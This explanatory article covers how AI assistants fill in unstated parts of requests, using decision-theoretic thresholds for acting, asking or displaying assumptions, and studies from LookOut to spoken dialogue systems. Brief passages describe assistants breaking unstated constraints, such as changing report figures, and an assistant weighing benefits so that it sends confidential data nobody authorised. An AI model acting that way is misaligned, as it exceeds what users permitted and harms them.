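# Showing users what an AI assistant assumes they want, so they can check and correct it

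## What does an assistant assume about what you want, and how could it show you?

An AI assistant is a program that carries out requests written in ordinary language. Current assistants run on large language models, which learned to produce text from large collections of writing, and many can also open files, edit documents or send email for the user. People seldom say everything they want in a request, so the assistant has to guess the rest, and it often does so without telling them. If a guess is wrong, the user finds out from the result or doesn't find out at all. Some researchers have proposed that assistants should show these guesses and let the user change them. It is still unclear how well that works and when it is worth the user's time.

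Suppose a manager types: "Clean up the quarterly report and send it to the team." A colleague from the same office would probably cope. The assistant has a fair amount to settle first:

- whether "clean up" means a copy-edit or a rewrite
- what the covering email should say
- which of two drafts in the folder is "the quarterly report"
- whether "the team" means the six people in finance or the forty on a mailing list with that name
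- whether it may change figures, for instance a total that doesn't match its column
- whether to send the email now or leave a draft for her to look at

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts missing information by what it concerns. The depth of the edit and the covering email are part of the goal, meaning the result that would count as finished. The right draft and the right team are context that the assistant needs to find. Limits on handling the figures and on sending are constraints on what it may do.

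Their experiment gives a reason to worry about constraints in particular. They took 48 computer tasks, made versions of each in which one kind of information was vague or absent, and ran 20 combinations of language model and surrounding software on them. When the goal was unclear, the completion rate was 57 percentage points lower than with the complete versions, partly because some systems stopped to ask and nobody answered. When the constraints were unclear, the completion rate was only 2 points lower, but the share of runs that kept within the constraints fell by 73 points. Part of that fall occurred because they scored the systems on rules that the request had left out. But the manager will also hold the assistant to a rule about figures that she never wrote down, and an altered total wouldn't make the report look unfinished.

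### Intent and the assistant's picture of it

*How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) defines a user's *intent* as the condition that the user's desire or intention places on what a system is to bring about. In the example, the intent might be that the finance team has a tidier report with the same figures. The manager may never have said that the figures should stay the same, but this is still part of her intent, because a report with different revenue would not be what she wanted. When people delegate a task instead of doing it themselves, the one acting is no longer the one who wants the result, so the assistant has to work from its own picture of the intent.

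An assistant's *intent model* is its current set of assumptions about what the user wants, whether written out or only held internally. A *user model* also covers the person's knowledge, habits, traits and general preferences. Wahlster's *Distinguishing User Models from Discourse Models* (1988) reserved the term "user model" for explicit assumptions about the user that may matter to the dialogue. Merely holding data about someone did not qualify. If Mr Jones asks a database for his bonus and it returns 40, the system has looked up a fact about him without assuming anything. Wahlster also expected the system to update and delete entries in the model, for example when a traveller says she doesn't want to take her children and then takes it back.

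Entries of that kind are easy to list, but a language model's assumption may exist only in the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Showing that assumption to the user then requires putting it into words.

An *underspecified request* leaves open a detail that the assistant must settle before it can act. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines the term more strictly, as a request that omits an essential requirement and so allows several valid but inconsistent behaviours. By that definition, leaving open the choice of recipients would make a request underspecified, but leaving open the wording of the covering email might not.

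The manager could sometimes write a better request, but people often don't know in advance what they will need to specify. For *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of logs from three junior researchers using an agent that searches the literature and writes reports. In 176 of the 203 queries they compared, the final version contained information missing from the first, such as a time period, a technical term or a criterion for the answer. The comparison shows what people add after seeing an answer, but not how often first queries fall short in general, because the team selected conversations in which the researcher had rephrased the query after seeing an answer.

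Very long requests can also hurt performance, which Yang and colleagues found could drop by 19% as a prompt specified more requirements. They tested models from 2024 and early 2025. Newer models probably cope better, but the user would still have to think of every requirement.

### Three reasons a detail is missing

Goal, context and constraint describe what is missing. Ram and colleagues also classify gaps into three kinds, according to why something is missing.

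A detail is *underconstrained* when any reasonable choice will do. For example, the manager has no view on how the covering email should read, so any sensible version would satisfy her.

A detail is *underexpressed* when the user has a definite answer but didn't give it. She already knows she means the six people in finance, but she left that out of her request.

A detail is *indeterminate* when the user hasn't decided it yet but will care about the outcome. The manager found the report hard to read and thought no further than "clean up". If the assistant showed her a lightly corrected version and a restructured one, she would accept one and reject the other. Until then, she has no answer for the assistant to find. From the outside, this looks like the case of the covering email, where she also has no answer, but only because she is indifferent. The taxonomy draws on the philosopher Michael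 Bratman, who described intentions as partial because people commit to an end and settle the details as they go.

The indeterminate gap also appears in *AcCoRD* (2026), a benchmark for shopping and travel agents that includes "triggered" preferences. For example, a buyer of running shoes who has never heard of carbon-fibre plates may want them as soon as the agent mentions a shoe that has one, but no direct question would have revealed this. The benchmark builds these preferences into simulated users (language models playing the customer), so it illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how common it is among people.

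*AcCoRD* also includes preferences that the user holds loosely, so that missing one reduces satisfaction but doesn't eliminate it. These fall between underconstrained and underexpressed, and fit neither category well. The manager might prefer the report as a PDF but be only mildly annoyed to get a Word file. Ram and colleagues treat how firmly a user holds a preference as a separate property, called commitment, and found that almost none of the systems they reviewed track it.

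An assistant can't tell from the wording of a request which kind of gap it contains. The manager may have no preference about the covering email, but if her director is fussy about tone, she has a definite view that she forgot to mention. The assistant therefore has to guess both the missing detail and whether the user has a view on it. The taxonomy can't settle the second question. Ram and colleagues classified the assumptions about users built into each system's design, because a published description of a system can't show what its users actually had in mind.

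### Four ways to respond

*AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) recorded how 18 models handled 86 everyday tasks and labelled what each did on reaching the first missing fact that could change the result. Models asked and waited, asked while carrying on, carried on and flagged their assumptions, or carried on without flagging them. Occasionally a model left out the part that depended on the missing fact. A designer can also let the user see and edit the assumptions, an option these labels don't cover because it depends on the interface as much as on the model. That leaves four main responses to the manager's request.

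The assistant can guess silently. This suits underconstrained details such as the choice of greeting, which the manager doesn't want to hear about. It can also work where convention supplies the answer. In 41% of the cases Yang and colleagues tested, models satisfied an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. The share was 71% for requirements about format, but only 23% for requirements that apply in particular circumstances, such as warning a traveller about the weather. The models were last year's or older, so the rates have probably risen. The difference between the two kinds of requirement is more useful than the rates themselves, because special circumstances are where a default would surprise a user. Song and colleagues give the example of someone who relies on public transport, books a room based on a travel plan, and then discovers that the plan assumes a car.

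The assistant can make a *stated assumption*, telling the user its guess as it goes ahead: "I took 'the team' to mean the six people in finance, and I left all the figures as they were." This works for a detail the user didn't fully express, provided they will recognise a mistake and can still undo it. Here, the user can still correct the figures if the report is a draft, but learning who the recipients were doesn't help if the email has already gone.

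The assistant can ask a *clarifying question*. Asking is again most useful for the underexpressed gap, because only the manager knows the answer. She can answer "Finance, or the whole mailing list?" in a few seconds. A question about the greeting would waste her time, and she may not have an answer to "How thoroughly should I edit?"

In *DiscoverLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) simulated users whose wants start out vague and become specific only as the assistant brings up relevant possibilities. They then instructed two models to help these users work out what they wanted. A Llama model mostly asked questions the users couldn't answer, and the share of wants it uncovered on drawing tasks fell from 45.6% to 40.0%. A Qwen model offered concrete options, and its share on creative writing tasks rose from 35.2% to 39.0%.

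The simulation's rules partly guaranteed this result, because they stop a simulated user from naming a want that nothing has yet brought up. Their study with 75 people is better evidence. Participants finished writing tasks faster and were more satisfied when they used a model trained to move between offering options and refining a draft. So showing the manager two versions of the opening paragraph may help her more than asking her about editing. But Ram and colleagues point out that what a user comes to want depends on which options the assistant happened to offer, so a different set might have led her to want something else.

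Finally, the assistant can show *editable assumptions*. Before acting, it might display:

> Recipients: finance (6 people)
> Edit: light corrections
> Figures: leave unchanged
> Sending: keep as draft

The manager changes "light corrections" to "rewrite", and the assistant acts on the change. PISTA, a spreadsheet agent described in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), already has a similar editable list of decisions, such as how to treat missing values.

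A display like this suits a request with several underexpressed details, because the user can scan it, change only what is wrong, and ignore the details she doesn't care about. Separate questions would make her answer every one. The display helps less with an indeterminate detail. "Edit: light corrections" gives an undecided person very little to react to, so she would also need to see a sample of each version. The choice of response depends on the kind of gap, but also on how likely the guess is to be wrong and how much worse a mistake would be than an interruption.

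### What published designs do

Ram and colleagues took the three gaps from philosophy and then applied them to existing designs. They searched eleven human-computer interaction venues for papers from January 2016 to August 2026 and found 1,352 records. Two of them screened the titles and abstracts, read 375 papers in full and discarded 182 of them. They added five that the search had missed and ended with 198 systems. Both coders independently classified a random sample of 50 papers and discussed their disagreements. They then divided the remaining papers, so most classifications depend on one person's reading.

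The designs mostly suit the users they assume. Systems built for undecided users tend to generate candidates, and systems that assume the user has a definite but unspoken answer tend to propose an interpretation for the user to confirm or correct. But most systems stick to one technique, even though a user's needs may change during a task. The manager, for example, could start out undecided about the rewrite and be quite sure half an hour later.

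Many systems keep a lasting record of what a user has asked for, and some let the user revise it. But systems that infer what someone wants from their actions, such as the path of a sketch or a log of computer use, rarely keep a lasting record of the inference that the user can inspect and change. Suppose the assistant has noticed that the manager cuts adjectives and concludes that she likes terse reports. If she can't see that conclusion, she can only put the adjectives back every quarter. If she could correct it, the correction would carry over to later reports. This is the main argument Ram and colleagues make for letting users directly inspect and change a system's record of their intent. They based the proposal on what they found missing and did not test it on users.

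Their review also covers only open-ended creative work such as writing, coding and design, and excludes systems for monitoring, configuration and operational control. It therefore covers tasks like cleaning up the manager's report but not sending it to the team, even though a wrong guess about the recipients is much harder to undo than a clumsy edit.

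## When is it worth asking or telling the user instead of acting?

A question takes the user a few seconds and some patience. A wrong guess may do no harm, or the user may have to spend an afternoon apologizing for it. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, compares asking and acting by their *expected utility*, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The option with the highest expected utility is the best choice.

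In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research applied this to software that offers help unasked. At the time, some interface researchers wanted agents that acted for the user, and others wanted better tools for users to operate themselves. Horvitz argued for combining the two in a *mixed-initiative interface*, where either the user or the system may take the next step. Several of his twelve design principles concern guesses about what the user wants. The system should weigh benefits and drawbacks before acting on an uncertain goal, ask about the uncertainties that matter most, make wrong guesses easy to dismiss, and let the user refine a result that is nearly right.

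### LookOut

Horvitz tried these ideas out in LookOut, a scheduling assistant that ran on top of Microsoft Outlook. When the user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to see their calendar or make an appointment. The estimate came from a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. The classifier could keep learning from whether the user opened the calendar soon after reading a message.

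Depending on that probability, LookOut did nothing, asked whether the user wanted help, or acted. To act, it searched the message for a date and time, opened the calendar and filled in an appointment, which the user could edit before saving. If someone had written "tomorrow" in an email sent yesterday, LookOut entered today's date. If it couldn't identify a day, it opened the calendar at the likely week and left the rest to the user. Horvitz preferred that an unsure system do less, but do it correctly. Users who preferred to start LookOut themselves could hover over its icon to see what it would do, then click if the guess was right.

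LookOut used a probability to decide whether to step in. To handle doubt about the date, it used an editable display or gave a vaguer answer. Horvitz's mathematics covers only the decision to step in.

### The two thresholds

Let G mean that the user has the goal the system suspects, and let E be the evidence, such as the text of an email. Then p(G|E), or p for short, is the probability of the goal given the evidence. A stands for acting, ¬ means "not", and u(A,G) is the value of acting when the user does have the goal, on a scale from 0 to 1. The expected utility of acting is:

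> eu(A|E) = p × u(A,G) + (1 − p) × u(A,¬G)

Doing nothing (¬A) and starting a dialogue (D) have formulas of the same shape:

> eu(¬A|E) = p × u(¬A,G) + (1 − p) × u(¬A,¬G)
>
> eu(D|E) = p × u(D,G) + (1 − p) × u(D,¬G)

Each formula gives a straight line when plotted against the probability that the user has the goal. Acting is usually the best option if the user has the goal and the worst if they don't. Doing nothing is the reverse. Asking is usually better than an unwanted action but worse than a wanted one, so its line is flatter. The system should choose the option whose line is highest at the current probability, which means switching options where the highest lines cross.

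Horvitz reads the crossings off a graph, but the algebra is short. Start by setting the formulas for asking and doing nothing equal. The threshold above which asking is better is:

> p = [u(¬A,¬G) − u(D,¬G)] / {[u(¬A,¬G) − u(D,¬G)] + [u(D,G) − u(¬A,G)]}

The top line is what a needless question costs. The bottom line adds what a useful question gains. Setting asking equal to acting gives the second threshold, above which the system should stop asking and act:

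> p = [u(D,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] / {[u(D,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] + [u(A,G) − u(D,G)]}

The thresholds depend on the situation. An unwanted window is more annoying to someone concentrating on other work, so the system should be more certain before opening one. A user in a hurry loses more if the system fails to help, so a lower probability is enough to justify acting.

### A worked example

The values below are invented. For the assistant working on the manager's report, "goal present" means that a particular guess about what the manager wants is right, and "do nothing" means leaving that step to her.

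| Option | Goal present | Goal absent | Expected utility | Best when p is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 − 0.6p | below 0.25 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 + 0.2p | between 0.25 and 0.75 |
| Act | 1 | 0 | p | above 0.75 |

Asking is better than doing nothing when p is above 0.25, the point where 0.6 + 0.2p = 0.8 − 0.6p. Acting is better than asking when p is above 0.75, the point where p = 0.6 + 0.2p. At p = 0.5, asking is worth 0.7, while acting and doing nothing are each worth 0.5.

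If the assistant asks and the user answers truthfully, the assistant can act when its guess is right, which is worth 1, and hold back when its guess is wrong, which is worth 0.8. The interruption lowers both values by 0.2, so asking is worth 0.8 when the guess is right and 0.6 when it is wrong.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same reasoning to decide when a language model should ask. It calculates how much better the model's best action would be, on average, once the model had the answer, and the model asks only if that improvement exceeds a penalty for asking. In the example, with a penalty of 0.2, the model should ask at p = 0.5, where an answer raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.9, but not at p = 0.9, where an answer raises it only from 0.9 to 0.98.

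Judged by the value of the information it would bring, a question is worthless if the answer wouldn't change what the assistant does, however uncertain the assistant is. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of an assistant on ambiguous factual questions, with a language model playing the user. One version asked questions to reduce its uncertainty, and the other asked only when it expected an answer to improve the result. With the largest word allowance and a small Llama model, the first averaged 9.1 questions per conversation and scored 0.54 out of 1 for correctness, while the second averaged 5.6 and scored 0.55.

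### Acting and showing the guess

When LookOut acted, it displayed the appointment for the user to edit. But Horvitz's formula assigns a single value, u(A,¬G), to acting on a wrong guess, whether or not the user notices the mistake. To separate the two cases, this reference adds a fourth option, acting and displaying the assumption, which is not in Horvitz's paper.

The same graph can include a fourth option. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that take the initiative, shows that the graph works for any finite number of options whose expected utilities are straight lines. The best option at each probability is still the one with the highest line, and an option whose line is never highest can be dropped. A fourth option is therefore worth including only if its line rises above the other three at some probability.

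Suppose that acting and displaying is worth 0.95 if the guess is right, a little less than silent action because the user has to read the display. If the guess is wrong, the value depends on the *catch rate*, q, which is the share of wrong assumptions on display that users notice and correct. A caught mistake is worth 0.5, because the user still has to put it right. A missed mistake is worth 0, as it would be without a display. The average value of a wrong guess is therefore 0.5q, and the expected utility is:

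> eu(display) = 0.95p + 0.5q(1 − p)

With q = 0.8, this becomes 0.4 + 0.55p. It exceeds the value of asking, 0.6 + 0.2p, when p is above about 0.57, and the value of silent action, p, when p is below about 0.89. The assistant should therefore still ask when p is between 0.25 and 0.57, act and show its guess when p is between 0.57 and 0.89, and act silently only when p is above 0.89.

Repeating the same steps without fixing q gives the whole range. Displaying the assumption is better than asking when p > (0.6 − 0.5q)/(0.75 − 0.5q), and better than acting silently when p < q/(q + 0.1).

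| Catch rate q | Display is best when p is |
|---|---|
| 1 | between 0.40 and 0.91 |
| 0.8 | between 0.57 and 0.89 |
| 0.5 | between 0.70 and 0.83 |
| 0.3 or less | never uniquely best |

The cut-off at q = 0.3 comes from p = 0.75, where asking and acting are worth the same. Display compares best with the other two at this point, because its line is steeper than the line for asking and flatter than the line for acting. Here display is worth 0.7125 + 0.125q and the other two are worth 0.75, so display is better only if 0.125q > 0.0375, which means q > 0.3. If users catch nothing, display is worth 0.95p, which is less than acting silently, because they spend time reading it without benefit.

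The case for showing assumptions therefore depends on the catch rate, which Horvitz didn't measure. Instead, he recorded how long several users looked at a message before opening the calendar, and found that the delay grew with the message's length, then levelled off. LookOut used this to time its offers. Measuring the catch rate would take experiments that test whether people correct a guess more often when they can see it, and he reports none.

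Nguyen-Hien and colleagues come close to making the catch-rate argument. Their assistant, REVOIR, counts the chance of a later correction as part of the value of acting now. For the question-answering test, they set the probability of a correction equal to the probability that the assistant's leading guess is wrong. In effect, this assumes that every wrong guess gets corrected (q = 1). When they let the simulated user correct answers, REVOIR asked an average of 2.6 questions, down from 5.6, and received 1.3 corrections. Correctness stayed about the same.

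This shows that an assistant can ask less when corrections are easy and reliable, but the simulated user knew what it wanted and checked every answer against it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also simulated an inattentive user, who sometimes replied with remarks like "Just go with your best guess," and found that REVOIR still performed well. That test covered people who won't answer, whereas a display is more likely to fail because someone skims it and accepts a mistake.

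### An edit and an email

Suppose the assistant is 70% sure that the manager wants her report lightly corrected, not rewritten. With the values above and a catch rate of 0.8, acting and telling her is worth 0.785, asking her is worth 0.74, acting silently is worth 0.70, and doing nothing is worth 0.38. The assistant should make the corrections, tell her that it kept them light, and save the original, so that she loses just a few minutes if it guessed wrong.

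The email is different because she can't unsend it. If the assistant names the recipients only after sending, she can still apologise, but the value of catching the mistake falls from 0.5 to almost zero. If that value is exactly zero, telling her afterwards is worth 0.95p, so in this calculation it is never better than sending the email without telling her.

The mistake could also be far worse than a bad edit. Suppose the report contains unpublished revenue figures, and sending it to the wrong people has a value of −4. (Values can be negative because only the relative distances between them affect the decision.) Acting is now worth p − 4(1 − p), or 5p − 4. Acting is better than asking only when 5p − 4 > 0.6 + 0.2p, so the assistant would have to be about 96% sure of the recipients before sending the email without asking.

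The assistant could instead prepare a draft, show the recipients and let her press send. She could then correct a wrong guess, but any mistake she missed would still go out. If she catches 80% of mistakes, a wrong guess is worth 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × (−4) = −0.4 on average, and the draft is worth 0.95p − 0.4(1 − p), or 1.35p − 0.4. This beats asking only above p = 0.87. Below that, the assistant should ask, "Finance, or the whole mailing list?" She might overlook the recipients in a draft, but she can't send the email without answering the question. The calculation assumes that she answers correctly.

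Higher stakes don't simply favour showing the user more. For the edit, displaying the guess became the best choice at 57% confidence. For the email, showing a draft became the best choice only at 87%, even with the recipients visible, because a missed mistake would do much more harm.

Some actions may not belong in this calculation. If an assistant only weighs harms against benefits, a large enough benefit can outweigh any harm, and the assistant might decide to send confidential figures that nobody allowed it to send. Tang and colleagues propose that, before any comparison of values, the user must have authorised the action and the probability of severe harm must be below a fixed level. They also require the system to verify permission rather than infer it from the user's behaviour. Under this rule, the manager's approval of every earlier email doesn't authorise the next one, but the assistant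 may still ask her for permission.

### Can an assistant know these numbers?

The example works neatly because its values are given. For real users they aren't, and few people could say how large a penalty to assign to an interruption at a given moment. Modest changes in these values can alter the decision. If the penalty for an interruption is 0.1 instead of 0.2, asking is better than silent action or doing nothing for any p between 0.125 and 0.875. If it is 0.4, asking is never uniquely the best of the three.

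LookOut came with default utilities that users could change. Users could also set the two thresholds directly, which is easier to understand: "ask me if you're at least 30% sure, and act if you're at least 90% sure." But a threshold chosen for one kind of action may be wrong for another. Someone who chose 90% for calendar entries would take a large risk with the manager's email, where the threshold in the example was 96%.

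Dong and colleagues found that the best confidence threshold depends heavily on the penalty for asking a question. They tested a range of fixed thresholds with Gemini 2.5 Flash in a guessing game that mixed animals with medical diagnoses, where a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal. When the penalty was very small, the best rule was to keep asking until the model was 90% confident. At ten times that penalty, 50% worked best, and at twenty times, it was best to ask nothing. Their own method, which needs no threshold, beat the best fixed rule at the three lowest penalties but lost at the two highest. At the highest penalty it scored −0.96, while never asking would have scored 0. With accurate estimates, a system that asks only when it expects a net gain shouldn't do worse on average than one that never asks, so unless it was unlucky, the model was overestimating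 what it would learn.

They also gave every question the same penalty, which they acknowledge is a simplification. The fifth question in a row is probably more annoying than the first, and deciding how often to confirm during a long task takes a separate model of the user's time.

Designers could avoid assigning values by copying what people do. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) gave 120 participants instructions such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" and asked how likely they would be to act or to ask a question. There were one, two or three possible choices, and a mistake might mean opening the wrong cabinet or breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. On a scale from 0 to 100, the rating for asking rose by about 20 points when there were two choices instead of one, but didn't rise again with a third. Higher stakes added only about 4 points. People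 responded to both the number of choices and the stakes, as decision theory predicts, but whether there was any doubt mattered much more than how much there was. An assistant that copied them would ask whenever a request was ambiguous, which may be fine for one pot, but the manager's short request contained half a dozen ambiguities.

The probabilities can be wrong too. A model is *well calibrated* if the guesses it is 70% sure of are right about 70% of the time. Dong and colleagues found that GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were reasonably calibrated when guessing animals and less so when diagnosing diseases. Asking a model to state its own confidence is often the only practical way to get a probability from a commercial model, but Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, lists overconfidence as a main weakness of this method. Overconfidence is a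 particular problem here because it makes the assistant more likely to act without telling the user. If the assistant is 90% sure about the manager's edit but is right only 70% of the time, it acts without telling her and gets 0.70, when showing her the guess would have been worth 0.785.

The probability used to decide whether to ask also has to measure uncertainty about the request. An agent shopping for a shirt may be unsure because hundreds of shirts look alike, or because the user never gave a size. Matsnev has the model report the first as confidence in its next action and the second as uncertainty about the request, and lets only the second trigger a question. A single confidence score would combine the two, so the assistant might ask about a difficulty the user can't help with.

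### When there is nothing to infer yet

Horvitz's formula assumes that G is already true or false and that the system is unsure which. This fits the recipients, because the manager knows whom she means, but it doesn't fit a detail she hasn't decided, such as how much editing she wants. In an example from Kim and colleagues, someone asks for a poem about an animal and realises they want it to be about a pet only after seeing one about a dog.

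For such a user, the calculation overestimates the value of asking, because the 0.8 or 0.6 assumed that an answer would tell the assistant what to do. If the manager says "I'm not sure," the assistant has used up 0.2 of her patience and still faces the same choice. Asking was therefore worse than choosing the better of acting and doing nothing. *Beyond expert users* (2026) similarly points out that if developers train and test an assistant with a simulated user who can answer anything, the best strategy is to bombard that user with questions at the start.

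The catch rate also loses its meaning when the user has no settled preference. If the assistant displays "Edit: light corrections" and the manager leaves it alone, she hasn't missed a mistake, because the guess didn't contradict anything she wanted. She might have accepted "Edit: rewrite" just as readily.

When a user has no stable preference, *Vision* (2026), a paper on assistants that estimate their own uncertainty about a user's preferences, suggests choosing the action that is easiest to reverse, or asking only when the consequences are substantial. For the report, the assistant could lightly correct a copy and keep the original, since the user can still ask for a rewrite after seeing the result. The assistant can wait until then to send the email.

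## What did earlier systems learn by showing people their own user models?

Horvitz didn't measure how often people catch a wrong guess, but other designers had some evidence. Long before language models, they built telephone services, search engines, teaching software and email filters that showed users what the software had inferred about them, and several tested what people did with the information. Microsoft's Office Assistant was far better known, but it gave users very little to inspect or correct.

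### The Office Assistant

The Office Assistant, the animated paperclip that Microsoft shipped with Office 97, came out of Lumière, a Microsoft Research project that began in 1993. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 2013; first published 1998) describes a prototype for Excel that monitored users for signs of trouble, such as a sudden pause, a search through several menus or an undone command. A Bayesian network, which represents how likely each sign is under each possible goal, used these signs to calculate the probability that the user needed each kind of help.

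Before building the prototype, the team had experts play the part of the program. From another room, they watched the screens of Excel users working on spreadsheet tasks and typed advice, which appeared on a second monitor. The experts could often work out what someone was trying to do, but they were usually unsure. When the experts guessed wrong, users often took the advice seriously and tried the features it described. The experts saw this, concluded that they had guessed right, and sent more advice along the same lines.

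An assistant that learns from behaviour could make the same mistake. If it suggests a chart and the manager spends ten minutes adjusting one, her clicks look like evidence that she wanted a chart all along. With practice, the experts learned to give less advice, break it into small steps, and begin with "if you are trying to do x, then...". That wording states the assumption, so a user who isn't trying to do x knows to ignore the rest.

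The Microsoft Office paperclip's best-known line, "It looks like you're writing a letter", showed users what the program had guessed, but they could only accept or dismiss its help. They couldn't tell it that the document was a report, or see what else it had inferred. Horvitz's later system, LookOut, at least let users edit the appointment it proposed.

### "Did you say Boston?"

Telephone services often guessed wrong because speech recognition was poor, so their designers used two ways of checking with the caller. *Explicit confirmation* asks only whether the system understood, as in "Did you say Boston?" *Implicit confirmation* puts the guess into the next question, as in "When do you want to fly to Boston?" This saves a step if the guess is right, but if it is wrong, the caller has to correct the destination as well as supply a date.

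Krahmer, Swerts and colleagues (2001), in *Error Detection in Spoken Human-Machine Interaction*, analysed 120 calls in which 20 people asked two Dutch systems for train times. One system relied mainly on implicit confirmation and the other used only explicit confirmation. Some of the systems' wrong guesses were misheard words, and others were default assumptions, such as that the caller wanted to travel today. People reacted in much the same way to both kinds of error, so the results are relevant to an assistant that gets every word right but still assumes the wrong thing.

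| Caller's reply | Explicit, guess right | Explicit, guess wrong | Implicit, guess right | Implicit, guess wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of words | 1.7 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 7.1 |
| Contains "no" or similar | 0% | 57% | 0% | 15% |
| Corrects a detail | 0% | 73% | 0% | 92% |
| Silence | 0% | 3% | 3% | 10% |

Callers did correct wrong guesses inside implicit questions, but it took them about twice as many words. They also rarely said "no", so a program that detected only that word would have missed most of the objections. Callers said nothing after 10% of the wrong implicit guesses, but this is harder to interpret because it amounts to only three of 29 replies. One caller had asked to travel on the first day of Christmas. When the system asked what time he wanted to leave on July 12, he said nothing, and it repeated the question. An assistant would make a similar mistake if it took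 users to approve of any assumption they didn't correct.

Another caller wanted to go from Eindhoven to Reuver. The system proposed Winsum, then Utrecht, then Zutphen. When it proposed Zutphen, everything else was right, but after the caller said no, it discarded the whole journey and asked for both stations again. The caller needed a way to change one detail and keep the others.

The correction rates in the table aren't catch rates, because Krahmer and colleagues excluded 44 exchanges that were hard to interpret, including those in which the caller accepted a wrong guess. They didn't report how many were of that kind. That left 145 wrong guesses, so even if all 44 excluded exchanges were accepted mistakes, callers let through less than a quarter of the total. The catch rate would then be close to the 0.8 used in the earlier examples, or above it. But these callers had advantages over someone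 glancing at a list on a screen. They had an assigned journey in mind, heard only a few guesses at a time, and had to reply before the call could go on.

Krahmer and colleagues proposed starting with implicit confirmation and switching to explicit confirmation when a reply suggests a problem. Two cues, whether the caller confirmed and how many details they corrected, were enough to classify 96% of replies correctly. Always assuming that nothing was wrong would have scored 68%. The 96% was close to a best case, because people had labelled the cues by hand. The test also treated a mistake as correct if the caller accepted it, so it measured how well a program can detect objections, and a wrong guess that nobody objected to would still go undetected.

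A user's reply can also make the system more or less sure of a guess without settling it. In *Constructing Accurate Beliefs in Spoken Dialog Systems*, Bohus and Rudnicky (2005) trained a model to revise the system's confidence in a guess each time the user responded to an attempt to confirm it. The model did significantly better than the hand-written rules that most systems used. In a user study with a working telephone system, reported in Bohus's *Belief Updating in Spoken Language Interfaces*, the method made conversations more successful and more efficient, whether recognition errors were rare or common.

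### A radar of search interests

SciNet, a search engine for scientific papers, was built for people who have only partly decided what they are looking for. A student new to robotics, for example, may not know which words to search for until they have seen some.

*Interactive Intent Modeling for Exploratory Search* (Ruotsalo, Peltonen and colleagues, 2018) describes a search system that responded to a query by showing its estimate of the user's interests as keywords on a radar display. A keyword's distance from the centre showed its estimated relevance, and keywords on related subjects sat at similar angles. The inner circle held the ten keywords that made up the current estimate, and the outer ring held up to 200 more that might become relevant next.

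A user who had searched for "computer vision" could drag "object recognition" towards the centre to give it more weight, or drag a keyword off the radar to reject it. Clicking the centre then updated the estimate, the radar and the list of papers. To do this, the system gave every keyword a new score:

> score = a · r + (c/2)‖a‖

Here r is the list of the user's ratings so far, each between 0 and 1, and a lists the weight each rating gets for the keyword being scored. The weights depend on to what extent the keywords occur in the same papers. Multiplying each rating by its weight and adding the results gives the estimated relevance. The other term, based on the length of a, is a bonus for uncertainty. It put some keywords on the radar because the user's reaction to them would be informative, and it kept the display from narrowing too quickly around the user's first choices. The team set c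 to 2.

Suppose the user has rated only "object recognition", giving it a 1, and that this rating has a weight of 0.4 for "stereo vision". The score for "stereo vision" is 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 = 0.8. If the user had dragged "object recognition" off the radar, the score would be 0.4 × 0 + 0.4 = 0.4. "Stereo vision" drops but doesn't vanish, because the system treats a drag as evidence of what the user wants, not as an order.

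In the main experiment, 30 graduate students each had half an hour to outline an essay on robotics or semantic search, using a database of more than 50 million papers. Ten used the radar. Another ten used the same intent model but saw its top ten keywords as a plain list. The remaining ten could only type queries. Experts who didn't know which system each student had used graded the outlines from 0 to 5. The average grade was 2.79 with the radar, 1.87 with the list and 1.88 with typed queries.

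People who used the list came across about 8% of the relevant but less obvious papers, and radar users about 9%, compared with 3% for people who could only type. *Directing Exploratory Search with Interactive Intent Modeling*, a 2013 report on the same experiment by Ruotsalo, Peltonen and colleagues, found that people also saw a larger share of these papers after adjusting keywords than after typing a query. But better search results led to better outlines only for the students with the radar.

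One explanation is that the radar helped users see how the subject was organized. A second experiment, with 24 people, supports this. The team fixed the queries in advance and did not let participants give the system feedback. Participants had two minutes to pick keywords that summed up the results, and they covered the main topics better with the radar than without it, though not the subtopics. So at least some of the benefit came from seeing related ideas laid out, and did not depend on being able to correct the system.

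The radar also made people less sure of what they had found. When asked if they were convinced they had found the right articles, students who used it in the main experiment averaged 2.6 out of 5, against 3.6 for those who typed queries. Ruotsalo and colleagues think the students may have noticed more directions than they had time to explore. In the second experiment, people trusted the radar less than the ordinary results page and found it harder to use, yet 16 of the 24 preferred it.

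Editing doesn't always help. In *NewsMe*, Wongchokprasitti and Brusilovsky studied a news service that let readers change their interest profiles and concluded that such changes "should be used with caution". A reader tired of repeated stories about a food recall could delete "food" from the profile, and then miss next month's recall of something in their own fridge. The reader wanted to skip stories they had already read, but a list of topics can't express that.

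### When the model is of what you know

Teaching software also keeps a user model, which mainly describes what a student knows. An *open learner model* is one the student can see, often as bars showing the program's estimate of how well they have mastered each topic. In the 1990s, Susan Bull and Helen Pain built one called Mr Collins for people learning Portuguese. Students recorded their confidence in their own knowledge next to the program's assessment, and could challenge an assessment they disagreed with. Judy Kay, a computer scientist, called a user model *scrutable* if people could examine it, find out why it contained what it did, and control how the program used it.

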